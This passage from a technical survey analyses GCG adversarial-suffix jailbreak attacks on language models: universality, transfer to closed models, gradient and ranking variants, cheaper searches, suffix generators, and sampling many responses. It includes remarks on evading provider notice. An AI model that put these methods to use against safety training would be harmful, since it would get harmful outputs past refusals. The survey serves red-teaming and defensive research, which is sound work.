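A third possible cause is the loss. A search on one request can lower it by fitting the words of that request's target without preventing a refusal. The targets for 25 requests have little in common besides their affirmative opening, so the total loss probably favors swaps that make the model generally more compliant. Huang and colleagues suspect that the usual loss leads fitted searches to poor local minima. On Llama-3, their most widely successful suffix worked on 18% of requests but had failed on the one it was made for. Among suffixes that had worked on their own request, the best worked on only 6% of requests. The large gain from adding a refusal-suppression term to the loss also supports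 this explanation.

The shared search also used more computation, since it tested each swap on up to 25 requests, but this alone does not guarantee a better suffix. AutoPrompt had the same advantage, but its shared suffix did worse on Llama-2 than its fitted ones, although that too was a single run. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a different optimizer, reports that one suffix optimized for 50 requests succeeded on them about as often as suffixes fitted to each. Of these explanations, luck has the most direct support for the 2023 figures, but it can't explain the requests that Huang and colleagues' fitted searches missed.

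### Does universality require many training requests?

Huang and colleagues conclude that a suffix optimized on one request and one model can already be universal, though fewer than 10% of their suffixes were. Their earlier workshop paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, describes GCG suffixes in general as "inherently universal", a broader claim than their later figures support.

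The best suffix was chosen using the same 50 requests that gave its 88% success rate, so the selection may have inflated that figure. The effect was only modest, since the suffix still succeeded on 80% of a separate set of harmful requests. The method requires a lot of computation. With the original batch size, 50 runs of 500 steps take 12.8 million loss evaluations, at least twice as many as a shared search on 25 requests. Testing every suffix on every request then requires generating 2,500 replies.

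Other researchers have also found that strong suffixes are uncommon. For *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues fitted 100 suffixes on Qwen 1.8B Chat, each to a single request. They analyzed only one, which worked on a wide range of requests, because suffixes that were both universal and transferable were hard to find. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif made 1,200 single-request suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and tested them on 741 instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

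Ben-Tov and colleagues also compared the two approaches at equal cost. They ran GCG separately on ten requests, then ran it once on all ten together, and repeated the comparison with three random seeds:

| Model | Average success of single-request suffixes | Seeds where at least one beat the shared suffix | Share of single-request suffixes that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
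| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 2 of 3 | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 3 of 3 | 33.6% |

On Gemma, training on several requests was clearly better. On Qwen, at least one of the ten separate suffixes always beat the shared one, but about two-thirds of them did worse, so an attacker would have to find out which were better. The single-request suffixes for Llama 3.1 were very weak on average but still often beat the shared ones, so some of the shared suffixes must have been weak too. Training separately gives an attacker ten chances at a good suffix instead of one. With only three seeds per model, these differences are uncertain. The shared search also used all ten requests from the start, so the comparison does not test the staged method that Zou and colleagues recommend.

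### Overfitting and transfer

The 2023 suffixes showed little sign of overfitting to their training requests, but in one run the suffix seemed to overfit to the models it was trained on. Zou and colleagues optimized this suffix against two Vicuna and two Guanaco models and tested it on closed models during the run. In the first half, the loss fell steeply and success on the closed models rose. In the second half, the loss fell more slowly and then leveled off, while success on the closed models began to fall. An attacker who tracked only the loss would have kept optimizing for too long. The main transfer tests used the suffixes with the lowest loss after 500 steps, so stopping earlier might have given higher success rates.

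In July 2023, Zou and colleagues' best ensemble succeeded on 86.6% of 388 requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. The ensemble consisted of three suffixes and a fourth made by joining them, and it succeeded on a request if at least one of the four did. The best single suffix before joining reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes transferred unusually well to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

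Meade and colleagues tested transfer more widely in 2024, on 13 open models. They made three suffixes with each combination of Vicuna and Guanaco that Zou and colleagues had used, and measured how much the suffixes raised the rate of harmful replies. Some suffixes transferred to Guanaco-7B and to another open chat model, MPT-7B-Chat. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling, all trained with preference alignment, the average increase was zero. Suffixes made on either the 7-billion or the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 did not transfer to the other. Even suffixes optimized on the larger model raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average.

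The title of that paper refers to transfer between models, so it does not contradict Huang and colleagues. Meade and colleagues agree that a suffix that works on its training requests usually works on new ones, and they have since retitled the paper *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They reproduced some of the 2023 results, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, but claim that GCG does not reliably find suffixes that transfer between models.

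Much of the remaining difference comes from how each group summarized its runs. Meade and colleagues averaged the results of three suffixes, which estimates how well a typical suffix works. Huang and colleagues reported the best of 50, which shows what an attacker can achieve with many attempts. If one suffix in ten were strong, three runs would have a 27% chance of producing at least one, and 50 runs would have a 99.5% chance.

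Transfer also depends on the target model. Huang and colleagues' best GCG suffixes transferred well to Vicuna and Mistral models, with success rates of up to 100%. But even the best of 50 suffixes made on another model succeeded on no more than 4% of requests to Llama-2 and 2% to Llama-3. The best suffixes from each source model succeeded on 50% to 92% of requests to GPT-3.5, but on at most 10% to GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Meade and colleagues also saw little transfer to GPT-4.

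## Changes that improve the choice of swaps

GCG often misses suffixes that would work, so researchers have changed almost every part of the search: how it computes the gradient, how it ranks tokens, how many it swaps at once, which string it starts from, where that string goes in the prompt, and how it divides its steps among runs. Most researchers measured their gains on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, because plain GCG already succeeds on nearly every request to models that are easier to attack, such as Vicuna.

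### Changing the gradient

A language model consists of a long chain of residual blocks. Each block computes something from its input, using either attention or a small network called an MLP, and adds the result to that input. The input thus also reaches the next block unchanged, along a path called the skip connection. In the backward pass, the gradient at a block's input is the sum of two parts:

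gradient = part from the skip connection + part from the attention or MLP module

In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the skip connection's and the module's contributions to the gradient partly cancel in most blocks of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their first change, LSGM, multiplies the module's contribution by 0.5 in every block. If the skip connection contributes 1.0 to some entry and the module −0.6, the ordinary gradient is 0.4 and the LSGM gradient is 0.7. The idea comes from attacks on image classifiers that use one model's gradients to fool another. LSGM affects only the shortlist of swaps, not the exact check.

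In tests of 500 steps on each of 100 AdvBench requests, LSGM raised the share of replies that began with the exact target from 54% to 72%, and the attack success rate under HarmBench's judge from 38% to 62%. Any factor between 0.3 and 0.9 helped, but shrinking the skip connection's part of the gradient instead reduced both rates to zero.

Their explanation is that the skip connection carries most of a swap's effect on the loss. To test this, they replaced the values on either the skip connection or the module's path with values from a slightly altered prompt, and the loss changed much more when they replaced those on the skip connection. But the skip connection carries the combined output of all earlier blocks, while a module adds the output of only one, so this difference would be likely even if both gradients were equally reliable. The success rates are better evidence for LSGM than this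 test.

The second change, LILA, alters the gradient at one token in a middle layer. It replaces the gradient there with the difference between the token's activation at the start of the search and its current activation, rescaled to the gradient's length. Earlier swaps have lowered the loss by moving the activation in some direction, and LILA favors swaps that would move it further in that direction. Replacing the gradient at only one token raised the rate of exact targets from 54% to 70%, while replacing it at every token in the layer, as the original image attack does, lowered the rate to 44%.

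Li and colleagues compared the combination with GCG at the same small batch and shortlist, and with GCG at its original settings. The small batch was 20 swaps per step, or 160 for Phi-3-Mini. These are success rates on models from 2023 and 2024:

| Model | GCG, small batch | LSGM and LILA, small batch | GCG, batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38% | 68% | 44% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 52% | 40% |
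| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 74% | 93% | 92% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 59% | 68% | 61% |

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a run took 3 minutes with the small batch and 85 minutes with the large one. The small-batch runs drew from only four tokens per position on the Llama and Mistral models, so they depended heavily on the gradient. A better gradient may matter less when the search tests 512 swaps from a longer shortlist. The comparison does not include a run of LSGM and LILA at that size.

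Momentum is a simpler change. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, argue that GCG's gradients are unstable from step to step, and average them over time:

m ← μm + (1 − μ)g

Here g is the current token gradient, m is the running average used to rank the tokens, and μ is the weight given to the previous average. With μ = 0, the method, MAC, is ordinary GCG. If a token's average score is −2 and its new score is +1, then μ = 0.6 gives −0.8, and the search still treats the token as promising. The older gradients come from earlier suffixes, so they may no longer describe the current one.

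Momentum made little difference for single requests. In 20-step runs on Vicuna-7B, judged by refusal phrases, GCG succeeded on 75.0% of requests and MAC on 72.4% to 76.6%, depending on μ. The gain was larger for a suffix shared by 20 requests, where the average success rate rose from 38.1% to 48.6%. However, the standard deviations over five runs were 9 and 15 percentage points, and 48.6% was the best result from four values of μ. The shared search also works through the requests one at a time, so momentum adds information about the other requests. Zou and colleagues' method already gets that information by summing gradients.

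### Changing the ranking

In the toy example from "Ranking token swaps with gradients", GCG ranked candidate B first because B was far away, even though A lay in a better direction and had a lower exact loss. *TAO-Attack* filters by direction first, keeping the k tokens at each position whose moves have the highest cosine similarity with the descent direction. It then samples from these, favoring tokens with the largest predicted drop in loss, and computes the exact loss of each resulting suffix.

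The cosines in the example are 0.95 for A, 0.89 for C and 0.50 for B. With k = 2, the filter keeps A and C. Their predicted drops are 1.5 and 0.5, so at the paper's temperature setting of 0.5 the search would draw A 88% of the time. With k = 3, the filter would also keep B, and the search would draw it 71% of the time because its predicted drop of 2.0 is the largest. A is therefore more likely to be drawn than B only if the filter removes B. In a real search the filter is strict, keeping 256 of about 32,000 tokens. However, it doesn't limit the length of a move, so it still keeps distant tokens in the right direction, for which the linear estimate is least reliable.

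An ablation tested the new ranking rule separately. GCG with an earlier variant's target template succeeded on 55% of requests and took 702 steps on average. Weighting the draws from GCG's shortlist by predicted gain, instead of drawing uniformly, left the success rate at 55% and reduced the average to 687 steps. The direction filter raised the success rate to 65% and reduced the average to 620 steps. The success rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the test used 20 requests and that the filter added two successes.

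Faster-GCG keeps GCG's score but adds a penalty for distance:

new score = e(b) · gᵢ + λ × distance from the current token to b

Lower scores are still better. In the toy example, A ranks first for any λ between about 0.23 and 1.09. Below that range B still ranks first, and above it C does, because C is closest. The right value therefore depends on the scale of a model's gradients and embeddings. In the published algorithm, the penalty applies only to tokens already on GCG's shortlist, so it can change which of them the search tests but cannot add a good token that the gradient ranking excluded.

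Li and colleagues made two other changes in Faster-GCG. The search draws high-ranked tokens more often than low-ranked ones, and it records tested suffixes so that it never tests one twice. About 6% of plain GCG's evaluations were repeats, so the record can save only a little. With all three changes, the attack succeeded on an average of 78.1% of requests across five open models released between July 2023 and February 2026. It used 32,000 evaluations per request, an eighth of GCG's usual number. The success rate was 88.7% on Qwen3.5-4B, one of the newest of the five models.

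### Several swaps per step and easier starting points

GCG replaces one token per step, which is slow and can leave it at a local minimum. In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025) combine swaps that the search has already tested. They take the seven single swaps with the lowest exact losses and build one suffix with the best swap, another with the best two, another with the best three, and so on. They then test these suffixes and keep the best.

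Merging swaps can escape the local minimum in the earlier two-token example, because combining the two bad swaps turns "A A" into "B B" in one step. Merging is not guaranteed to help in general, because two swaps that help separately may interfere with each other. The search can still choose the best single swap in that case, because it is among the merged suffixes tested.

On 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a limit of 1,000 steps, merging raised the success rate from 54% to 72% and cut the average number of steps from 510 to 418. Each step took 2% longer.

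Jia and colleagues also changed the starting suffix. They first searched for up to 1,000 steps on one easy request, then started every other search from the suffix they found. With GCG's ordinary update, this raised the success rate from 54% to 68% and reduced the average number of steps to 180. It probably works because targets for different requests share an affirmative opening, so a suffix that produces one target needs less change to produce another. Combining merged swaps, this starting suffix and a new target template gave a 100% success rate in an average of 55 steps, not counting the first search.

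Starting from an easy suffix can hide differences between search methods. Jia and colleagues compared their attack with a random search that uses no gradients. Both succeeded on every request with such a start, but without it their attack succeeded on 82% of requests and the random search on 50%.

Most papers call Jia and colleagues' combined attack I-GCG. *Claudini*, however, uses that name for Li and colleagues' work on LSGM and LILA, and calls Jia and colleagues' method MC-GCG. Results reported for "I-GCG" in different papers may therefore come from different attacks.

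MAGIC makes several swaps at once without first testing each one alone. Li and colleagues found that GCG's best swaps usually replace tokens whose own gradient score is positive, so MAGIC changes only those positions. If there are j such positions, each candidate suffix replaces about √j tokens.

A positive score is only a rough sign that a position needs changing, because the predicted drop in loss depends on the difference between the current token's score and its replacement's. Suppose the current token at one position scores −1 and the best alternative −4, while at another position they score 0.5 and −1. The first position has the larger predicted drop, 3.0 against 1.5, but MAGIC would skip it because its current token has a negative score.

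On the same model and with the same limit of 1,000 steps, MAGIC raised GCG's success rate from 54% to 74% and reduced the average from 510 steps to 334. The paper's introduction gives the rate as 80%, but its results tables give 74%. Li and colleagues also combined each way of updating the suffix with Jia and colleagues' target and starting point:

| Target and starting suffix | GCG | Merged swaps | MAGIC |
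|---|---|---|---|
| Standard target, standard start | 54% | 72% | 74% |
| New target, standard start | 82% | 62% | 64% |
| Standard target, easy start | 68% | 98% | 100% |
| New target, easy start | 80% | 100% | 100% |

MAGIC and merged swaps never differed by more than one request in 50. With the new target and a standard start, both did considerably worse than plain GCG, though GCG took about twice as many steps. How much a new update rule helps therefore depends on the target and starting suffix used with it.

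### Position and length

GCG usually puts its tokens after the request. Carlini and colleagues had found that ARCA did worse when its tokens came first, but Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, found that neither position was consistently better for GCG. They optimized prefixes and suffixes on 100 AdvBench requests for each of five open models. Prefixes succeeded more often on Qwen2.5-7B (60% against 45%), and suffixes succeeded more often on Mistral-7B (94% against 71%). On the other three models, suffixes led by 1 to 8 percentage points.

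Each finished string was also tested as both a prefix and a suffix, without further optimization, and the attack counted as a success if either position worked. On Vicuna-7B, this raised the success rate for strings optimized as prefixes from 83% to 99%. Because testing both positions gives the attacker two attempts per request, a fairer baseline would be two different strings in the same position, which the experiment did not include.

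Two related methods treat the adversarial tokens separately instead of moving them as a block. *SlotGCG*, by Jeong and colleagues (2026), searches for the best places in a prompt to insert them. *Mask-GCG*, by Mu and colleagues (2025), prunes tokens that the suffix may not need.

Suffix length can also vary with the difficulty of the request. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, object that a fixed search wastes effort on easy requests and stops too early on hard ones. In each round, their method, DJA, samples replies from the model, selects one as the target, and optimizes the suffix toward it for up to ten steps. If no reply is suitable, DJA samples more. If the search stalls despite a suitable target, it lengthens the suffix.

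With no limit on the number of rounds, DJA succeeded on all 100 AdvBench requests for each of 40 open models, using an average of 13.7 rounds and 7.3 suffix tokens. The average ranged from 1.6 rounds on Llama-3.1-8B to 65 on GPT-OSS-20B, where one request took 402. These figures support the claim that requests and models differ greatly in difficulty.

The results for DJA are less informative about GCG, because DJA's default version optimizes a continuous relaxation instead of swapping tokens. With at most 300 optimization steps for every method, DJA succeeded on an average of 98.8% of requests across four models, compared with 25.5% for GCG. But the judge scores replies on the same five qualities that DJA uses to choose its targets. Harmfulness has a weight of 0.4, and the other four qualities, such as relevance and coherence, have weights of 0.15 each. A reply passes at 0.6, so one that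 scored zero for harmfulness and the maximum for everything else would count as a success. Xiu and colleagues' step count also excludes the replies that DJA samples in each round.

### Many short runs

*Breadth Beats Depth* uses the variation between GCG runs to search for one suffix that works on many requests. Its method, BOSS, divides the 500 steps of a single run into ten runs of 30 steps, then selects four of the resulting suffixes and continues each for 50 steps. It picks the final suffix from all 14 results, so a suffix from a short run can still be chosen if further steps made the others worse.

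To select suffixes, BOSS first discards those that reach a low loss on too few of the training requests. It ranks the rest by a weighted combination of the average loss over all requests and the average loss on the hardest half, so a suffix that fails on hard requests is less likely to rank well because of low losses on easy ones. For example, losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.0 average 0.9, which is lower than the average of four losses of 1.0, but the average over the hardest half is 1.6 rather than 1.0.

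With 20 training requests, BOSS raised GCG's average success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.7% to 78.7% over three seeds. The rate was 55.0% when BOSS used the new criteria only to choose which runs to continue and made the final choice by average loss. It was 65.2% when BOSS used the new criteria only for the final choice. Much of the gain therefore came from choosing better among the suffixes, especially at the end. With the total fixed at 500 steps, starting with several runs also produced suffixes that transferred better to other models than starting with one, though adding more runs did not always help.

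The test prompt instructs the model to begin with the target, so these success rates are not comparable with those from ordinary GCG experiments. BOSS took 195 minutes and GCG took 471, although both made 500 updates. Dividing the same number of updates among several runs does not by itself save time, so the difference must have another cause, such as doing some of the runs in parallel.

### Which gains had a fair baseline?

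The combination of LSGM and LILA has the best support. With the same number of steps and tested swaps as GCG, and in about the same time, it led GCG by 68% to 38% on 100 requests, a gap much too large to be chance. It also beat GCG at the original settings on all four models, though by only one point on Mistral. Li and colleagues tuned the scaling factor and the layer on the same model and benchmark, but a wide range of factors and every layer they tried improved on GCG.

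Merged swaps and MAGIC also had nearly equal compute per step. But with 50 requests, a rise from 54% to 72% is only nine more successes, which is close to what chance could produce. Zhang and Wei matched the compute for momentum, but momentum's gain on single requests was within the variation between runs. In longer tests by Jia and colleagues, MAC beat GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat by 56% to 54%, a difference of one request.

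Researchers equalize tuning across methods less often than they equalize compute. Jia and colleagues chose to merge seven swaps after testing several values on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model on which they reported the largest gain. When GCG is the baseline, researchers usually run it with its published settings or those of the new method. GCG's reported success rate on single requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat has ranged from 34% to 58%, a wider spread than the gain from merged swaps. Rankings can also reverse in a new setting. *Breadth Beats Depth* reports that Jia and colleagues' attack, without the new selection method, succeeded on 29.8% of requests to the same model, compared with 43.7% for GCG. Ranking these variants therefore requires the same budget and tuning procedure for each, as in the tests under "Comparing search methods at equal compute".

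## Changes that make a search cheaper

Choosing better swaps shortens a search, but each step can still take a lot of computation. The total for one request is roughly

compute per request = steps × compute per step + one-time cost / number of requests

where the one-time cost covers anything prepared in advance, such as a model trained to write suffixes. An attacker can save on any of these terms. Researchers report the savings in steps, running time or FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), and these units can disagree. A step count ignores how much work a step takes. Running time depends on hardware and software, which can change it by orders of magnitude without changing the attack, as Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, point out. FLOPs avoid that problem but ignore the time a processor spends waiting for memory.

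### Where the compute goes

*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B takes 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, while sampling a 256-token response takes 3.8 × 10¹². By these figures, a step takes as much compute as about 87 responses, although the paper's main text gives the ratio as 92.

Nearly all of this goes into computing the exact losses of the candidates. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG with 128 candidates per step and estimated the compute of the search as

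(128 + 3) × 2NL

where N is the number of parameters, L is the number of tokens in the input, and 2NL is the usual estimate for one forward pass. The 3 stands for the gradient. Replacing it with 2 or 4 changed the total by only about 1% on large models. Cheaper steps therefore have to come from checking fewer candidates or spending less on each.

The simplest way to check fewer candidates is to use a smaller batch. In the tests of LSGM and LILA on Llama-2-7B-Chat, cutting plain GCG's batch from 512 candidates to 20, along with using a smaller shortlist, made a run about 28 times faster and lowered the success rate by only six percentage points. More elaborate ways of saving compute should be compared with this one.

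*Making a SOTA Adversarial Attack on LLMs 38x Faster* (Haize Labs, 2024) describes accelerated coordinate gradient (ACG), which is meant to reduce the number of steps. ACG replaces several tokens at once early in the search and gradually drops to one. It also stores the best suffixes found so far and continues from them, so one bad step doesn't lose a good suffix. The 38-fold speedup is in running time and comes partly from engineering improvements, so it doesn't show how many steps the new search rule saves.

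### Reusing the start of the prompt

In a chat model, the internal values at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. All the candidates in a batch share the same system prompt and request, so the software can process that part once and reuse the cached results for every candidate. If there are 60 tokens before the suffix and 45 in the suffix, markers and target, caching reduces the number of tokens processed per candidate from 105 to 45. The losses stay the same apart from rounding, so caching doesn't affect the attack's success. An attacker who puts the adversarial string before the request can reuse much less.

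The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B already takes caching into account. Beyer and colleagues estimate that processing one full prompt takes 3.2 × 10¹² FLOPs, so processing 512 candidates without caching would take at least 1.6 × 10¹⁵, about five times the figure reported for a step. Caching probably explains much of the difference, and discarding candidates whose tokens change when typed may explain some of it.

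### Probe sampling

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, use a small draft model to decide which candidates the target model should check. Their main draft model was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. After GCG has drawn its 512 candidates, each step works as follows:

1. The draft model computes the loss of every candidate.
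2. Meanwhile, the target model computes the exact loss of 32 candidates drawn at random, called the probe set.
3. The algorithm compares how the two models rank the probe set and computes an agreement score α between 0 and 1.
4. It keeps the (1 − α) × 512 / 8 candidates with the lowest draft-model losses, and the target model checks those.
5. The candidate with the lowest exact loss, from either the probe set or the kept set, becomes the new suffix.

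The more the models agree, the fewer candidates the target model has to check. GPT-2's average agreement score was 0.45, which leaves about 35 candidates. The target model then checks at most 67 candidates, including the probe set, instead of 512.

The table gives results for 100 AdvBench requests, with 500 steps each, on two models from 2023. Simulated annealing is a search rule that sometimes accepts a worse suffix, but less often as the search goes on.

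| Model | Method | Success rate | Seconds per step | FLOPs per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 69% | 9.2 | 202 × 10¹² |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG with annealing | 68% | 2.7 | 51 × 10¹² |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Probe sampling | 81% | 2.6 | 41 × 10¹² |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Probe sampling with annealing | 74% | 1.6 | 32 × 10¹² |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 99% | 4.8 | 107 × 10¹² |
| Vicuna-7B | Probe sampling | 100% | 2.3 | 53 × 10¹² |

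Probe sampling made steps on Llama-2 3.5 times faster and cut their FLOPs by a factor of five, without lowering the success rate. The test for success was only a check for refusal phrases, but it was the same for every method. The paper's main reported speedup of 5.6 includes annealing, which by itself made steps 3.4 times faster. Adding probe sampling to annealing made them only another 1.7 times faster. Annealing normally changes only which candidate a search accepts, so the drop in FLOPs with annealing suggests that this version also checked fewer candidates.

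Zhao and colleagues suggest that success rose because filtering adds useful randomness to a greedy search. One of their own tests makes this doubtful. When they enlarged the probe set to the whole batch, the target model checked every candidate and the search kept the best one, which is the same as plain GCG if the probe set contains no repeats. This version succeeded on 87% of the validation requests, compared with 66% for plain GCG. The filter can't explain this gap, which probably comes from variation between runs or a difference in the code. Ordinary probe sampling succeeded on 85% of the requests and was 3.7 times faster than the 87% version.

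It is also unclear how much the draft model contributes. The published agreement score is

α = 1 − 3 Σd² / (k(k² − 1))

where k is the size of the probe set and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score 0, and unrelated rankings average 0.5. By this formula, GPT-2's mean of 0.45 is no better than chance. The ordinary Spearman correlation has a 6 in place of the 3, and if the experiments used that version, 0.45 would indicate moderate agreement.

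Results with other draft models also raise doubts about the agreement score. Flan-T5 had the highest agreement (0.61) but the lowest success rate (57%), while Sheared-LLaMA, a pruned version of Llama 2, had the lowest agreement (0.35) and the highest success rate (91%). Testing plain GCG with about 67 candidates per step would show how much of the saving requires a draft model.

### Predicting the gradient

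*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* removes the backward pass. A linear formula, fitted in advance for one model, estimates the gradient from the activations in a middle layer, which the forward pass computes anyway. GCG then builds its shortlists from the estimate and checks candidates as before.

Success rates on HarmBench barely changed. They went from 49.4% to 50.9% on Qwen2.5-3B, from 17.2% to 19.4% on Llama-2-7B and from 5.0% to 4.4% on Qwen3-4B. The attack processed about 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second. The searches were short, with 25 steps and a ten-token suffix.

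This speedup in running time is hard to reconcile with the FLOP estimates. If each step checks hundreds of candidates, removing the gradient should save only a percent or two of the compute. Zhao and colleagues also found that computing the gradient took little of the running time. The gradient-prediction experiments may have run the backward pass very inefficiently or used a small batch.

The paper's headline figure, a 532% increase in successful attacks per second, is for a different attack. That attack changes the embeddings directly in a single step and checks no candidates, so the backward pass makes up much more of its computation. Its success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 12.6% to 6.8%.

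Fitting the formula also takes compute. For GCG on HarmBench, the fitting used 16,640 training examples, each with an exact gradient, while ordinary GCG would have needed only 8,000 gradients to attack all 320 test prompts. The method can therefore reduce the total number of gradient computations only when an attacker has many more prompts for the same model.

### Generators trained on past suffixes

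A universal suffix and a model trained to write new suffixes both spread the initial computation over many requests. *AmpleGCG* (2024), by Liao and Sun, trains a language model on successful suffixes from GCG runs so that it can propose suffixes for a new request without a search. Suffixes from the same GCG step differ by only one token, so the training set includes suffixes from different ranges of the loss for variety. *AdvPrompter* trains a language model to write readable suffixes in seconds.

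Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, trained a much smaller generator on 1,686 GCG suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues had released. It ignores the request and simply produces strings that resemble the training suffixes. They compared it with GCG and AmpleGCG-Plus, a later version of AmpleGCG, on Llama-2-13B-Chat, a 2023 model:

| Method | Suffixes tried per request | Success rate | Seconds to produce them |
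|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1 | 22% | 366.85 |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | 100 | 99% | 3.46 |
| SALSA | 100 | 96% | 0.041 |

These times exclude the GCG runs that produced the training data and the work of testing the suffixes. An attacker with 100 suffixes has to obtain and judge up to 100 responses. At the rates for Llama 3.1 8B, processing the prompts and sampling the responses would take about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or two GCG steps. This is far less than a full search, but including testing would considerably reduce SALSA's 85-fold speed advantage over AmpleGCG-Plus.

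The success rates are also based on different numbers of attempts, one versus a hundred. SALSA succeeded on 73% of requests with 25 suffixes, 48% with 15 and 5% with one. If every suffix had an independent 5% chance on every request, at least one would work 72% of the time with 25 suffixes and 99% of the time with 100. The reported figures are close to these, so most of SALSA's success comes from trying many individually weak suffixes.

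### More steps or more responses?

An attacker can also make many attempts with a single suffix, because sampling gives a different response each time. GCG experiments usually generate one response at the end, which takes less than 0.01% of the compute in a default run. Beyer and colleagues tested whether an attacker with a fixed budget should spend more of it on responses. They used the first 100 HarmBench requests and counted a request as a success if at least one response was harmful:

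| Model | No suffix, 1,000 responses | 5 steps, 50 responses | 250 steps, 1 response | 250 steps, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 45% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 9% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to return to refusal | 9% | 4% | 4% | 52% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, running 5 steps and sampling 50 responses takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, while running 250 steps and sampling one response takes 8.3 × 10¹⁶. The first option succeeds more often with about 1/45 of the compute. After 250 steps, sampling 50 responses instead of one adds about 0.2% to the compute and more than doubles the success rate.

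Optimization is still necessary on some models. On the Llama 2 model trained to return to refusal, sampling 1,000 responses without a suffix or 50 responses after five steps achieved little, but sampling 50 responses after 250 steps succeeded on 52% of requests. GCG's steps mostly made refusals less common, and on most models they hardly changed the share of non-refusals that were seriously harmful.

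Beyer and colleagues also replaced the affirmative target with a loss that makes the first token of the response as unpredictable as possible. This makes many different openings likely, some of which lead to compliance. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 5 steps and 50 responses, this loss succeeded on 64% of requests, compared with 46% for the usual target. With 250 steps and one response, it succeeded on 29%, compared with 37%. A search objective that does worse on a single response can therefore be the better choice for an attacker who samples many.

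More responses also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Human raters found that only 59% of the single responses the judge had marked as harmful were harmful, and 54% in runs where it had marked just one of many responses. Correcting for these errors in the main comparison of attacks lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 32% to 25% with one response and from 65% to 62% with 50. The correction for 50 responses may be too small if the judge tends to make the same mistake on similar responses, but the gap between 25% and 62% is large enough that sampling more responses very likely helps.

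The reduction in FLOPs may not shorten the running time proportionally. A model writes a response one token at a time, which uses a graphics processor less efficiently than scoring a batch of complete candidates, so an attacker has to generate many responses in parallel to get the full benefit. Sampling from a commercial service also requires sending the same harmful request dozens of times, which the provider may notice. With a search on a downloaded model, the attacker sends the provider nothing until the suffix is ready.

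## Comparing search methods at equal compute

GCG uses nearly all its compute to check token swaps. A continuous relaxation instead uses gradient steps to adjust a mixture of tokens at every position, then converts the mixtures into real tokens. GBDA and PEZ, two early relaxations, did badly against chat models. Researchers have since developed four more, and report that each matches or beats GCG with less compute or in less time. Most of these comparisons gave the methods different budgets or different amounts of tuning. *Claudini* compared 33 published methods at the same number of FLOPs and tested how much tuning changes the ranking.

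### Adjusting a mixture of tokens

Each relaxation gives every suffix position a list of weights, one per vocabulary token. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, but an ordinary gradient step can break both rules. In this toy example, the step adds 0.3 to the weight of "soup" and 0.1 to "bread", leaves "please" alone and takes 0.2 from "!":

| | soup | bread | please | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
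| Weights before the step | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After an ordinary gradient step | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Corrected by PGD | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected by ADC, keeping two tokens | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponentiated gradient step instead | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves to the nearest valid weights. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) do this by subtracting the same amount from every weight, here 0.1, and setting negative results to zero. This removes tokens from the mixture completely, which a softmax cannot do. In one run, the number of tokens left at each position fell from about 65,000 to 10. A second projection pushes the weights away from an even mixture, for example from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.2.

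After each step, PGD takes the token with the largest weight at every position, computes the loss of the resulting suffix, and saves the best suffix so far. In their later work on REINFORCE, Geisler and colleagues also convert these tokens to text and back, so that the suffix produces the same tokens when typed.

Adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimization (ADC) reduces the number of tokens in the mixture as the search gets closer to the target. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, set the number of tokens to keep at each position to

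S = eʷ

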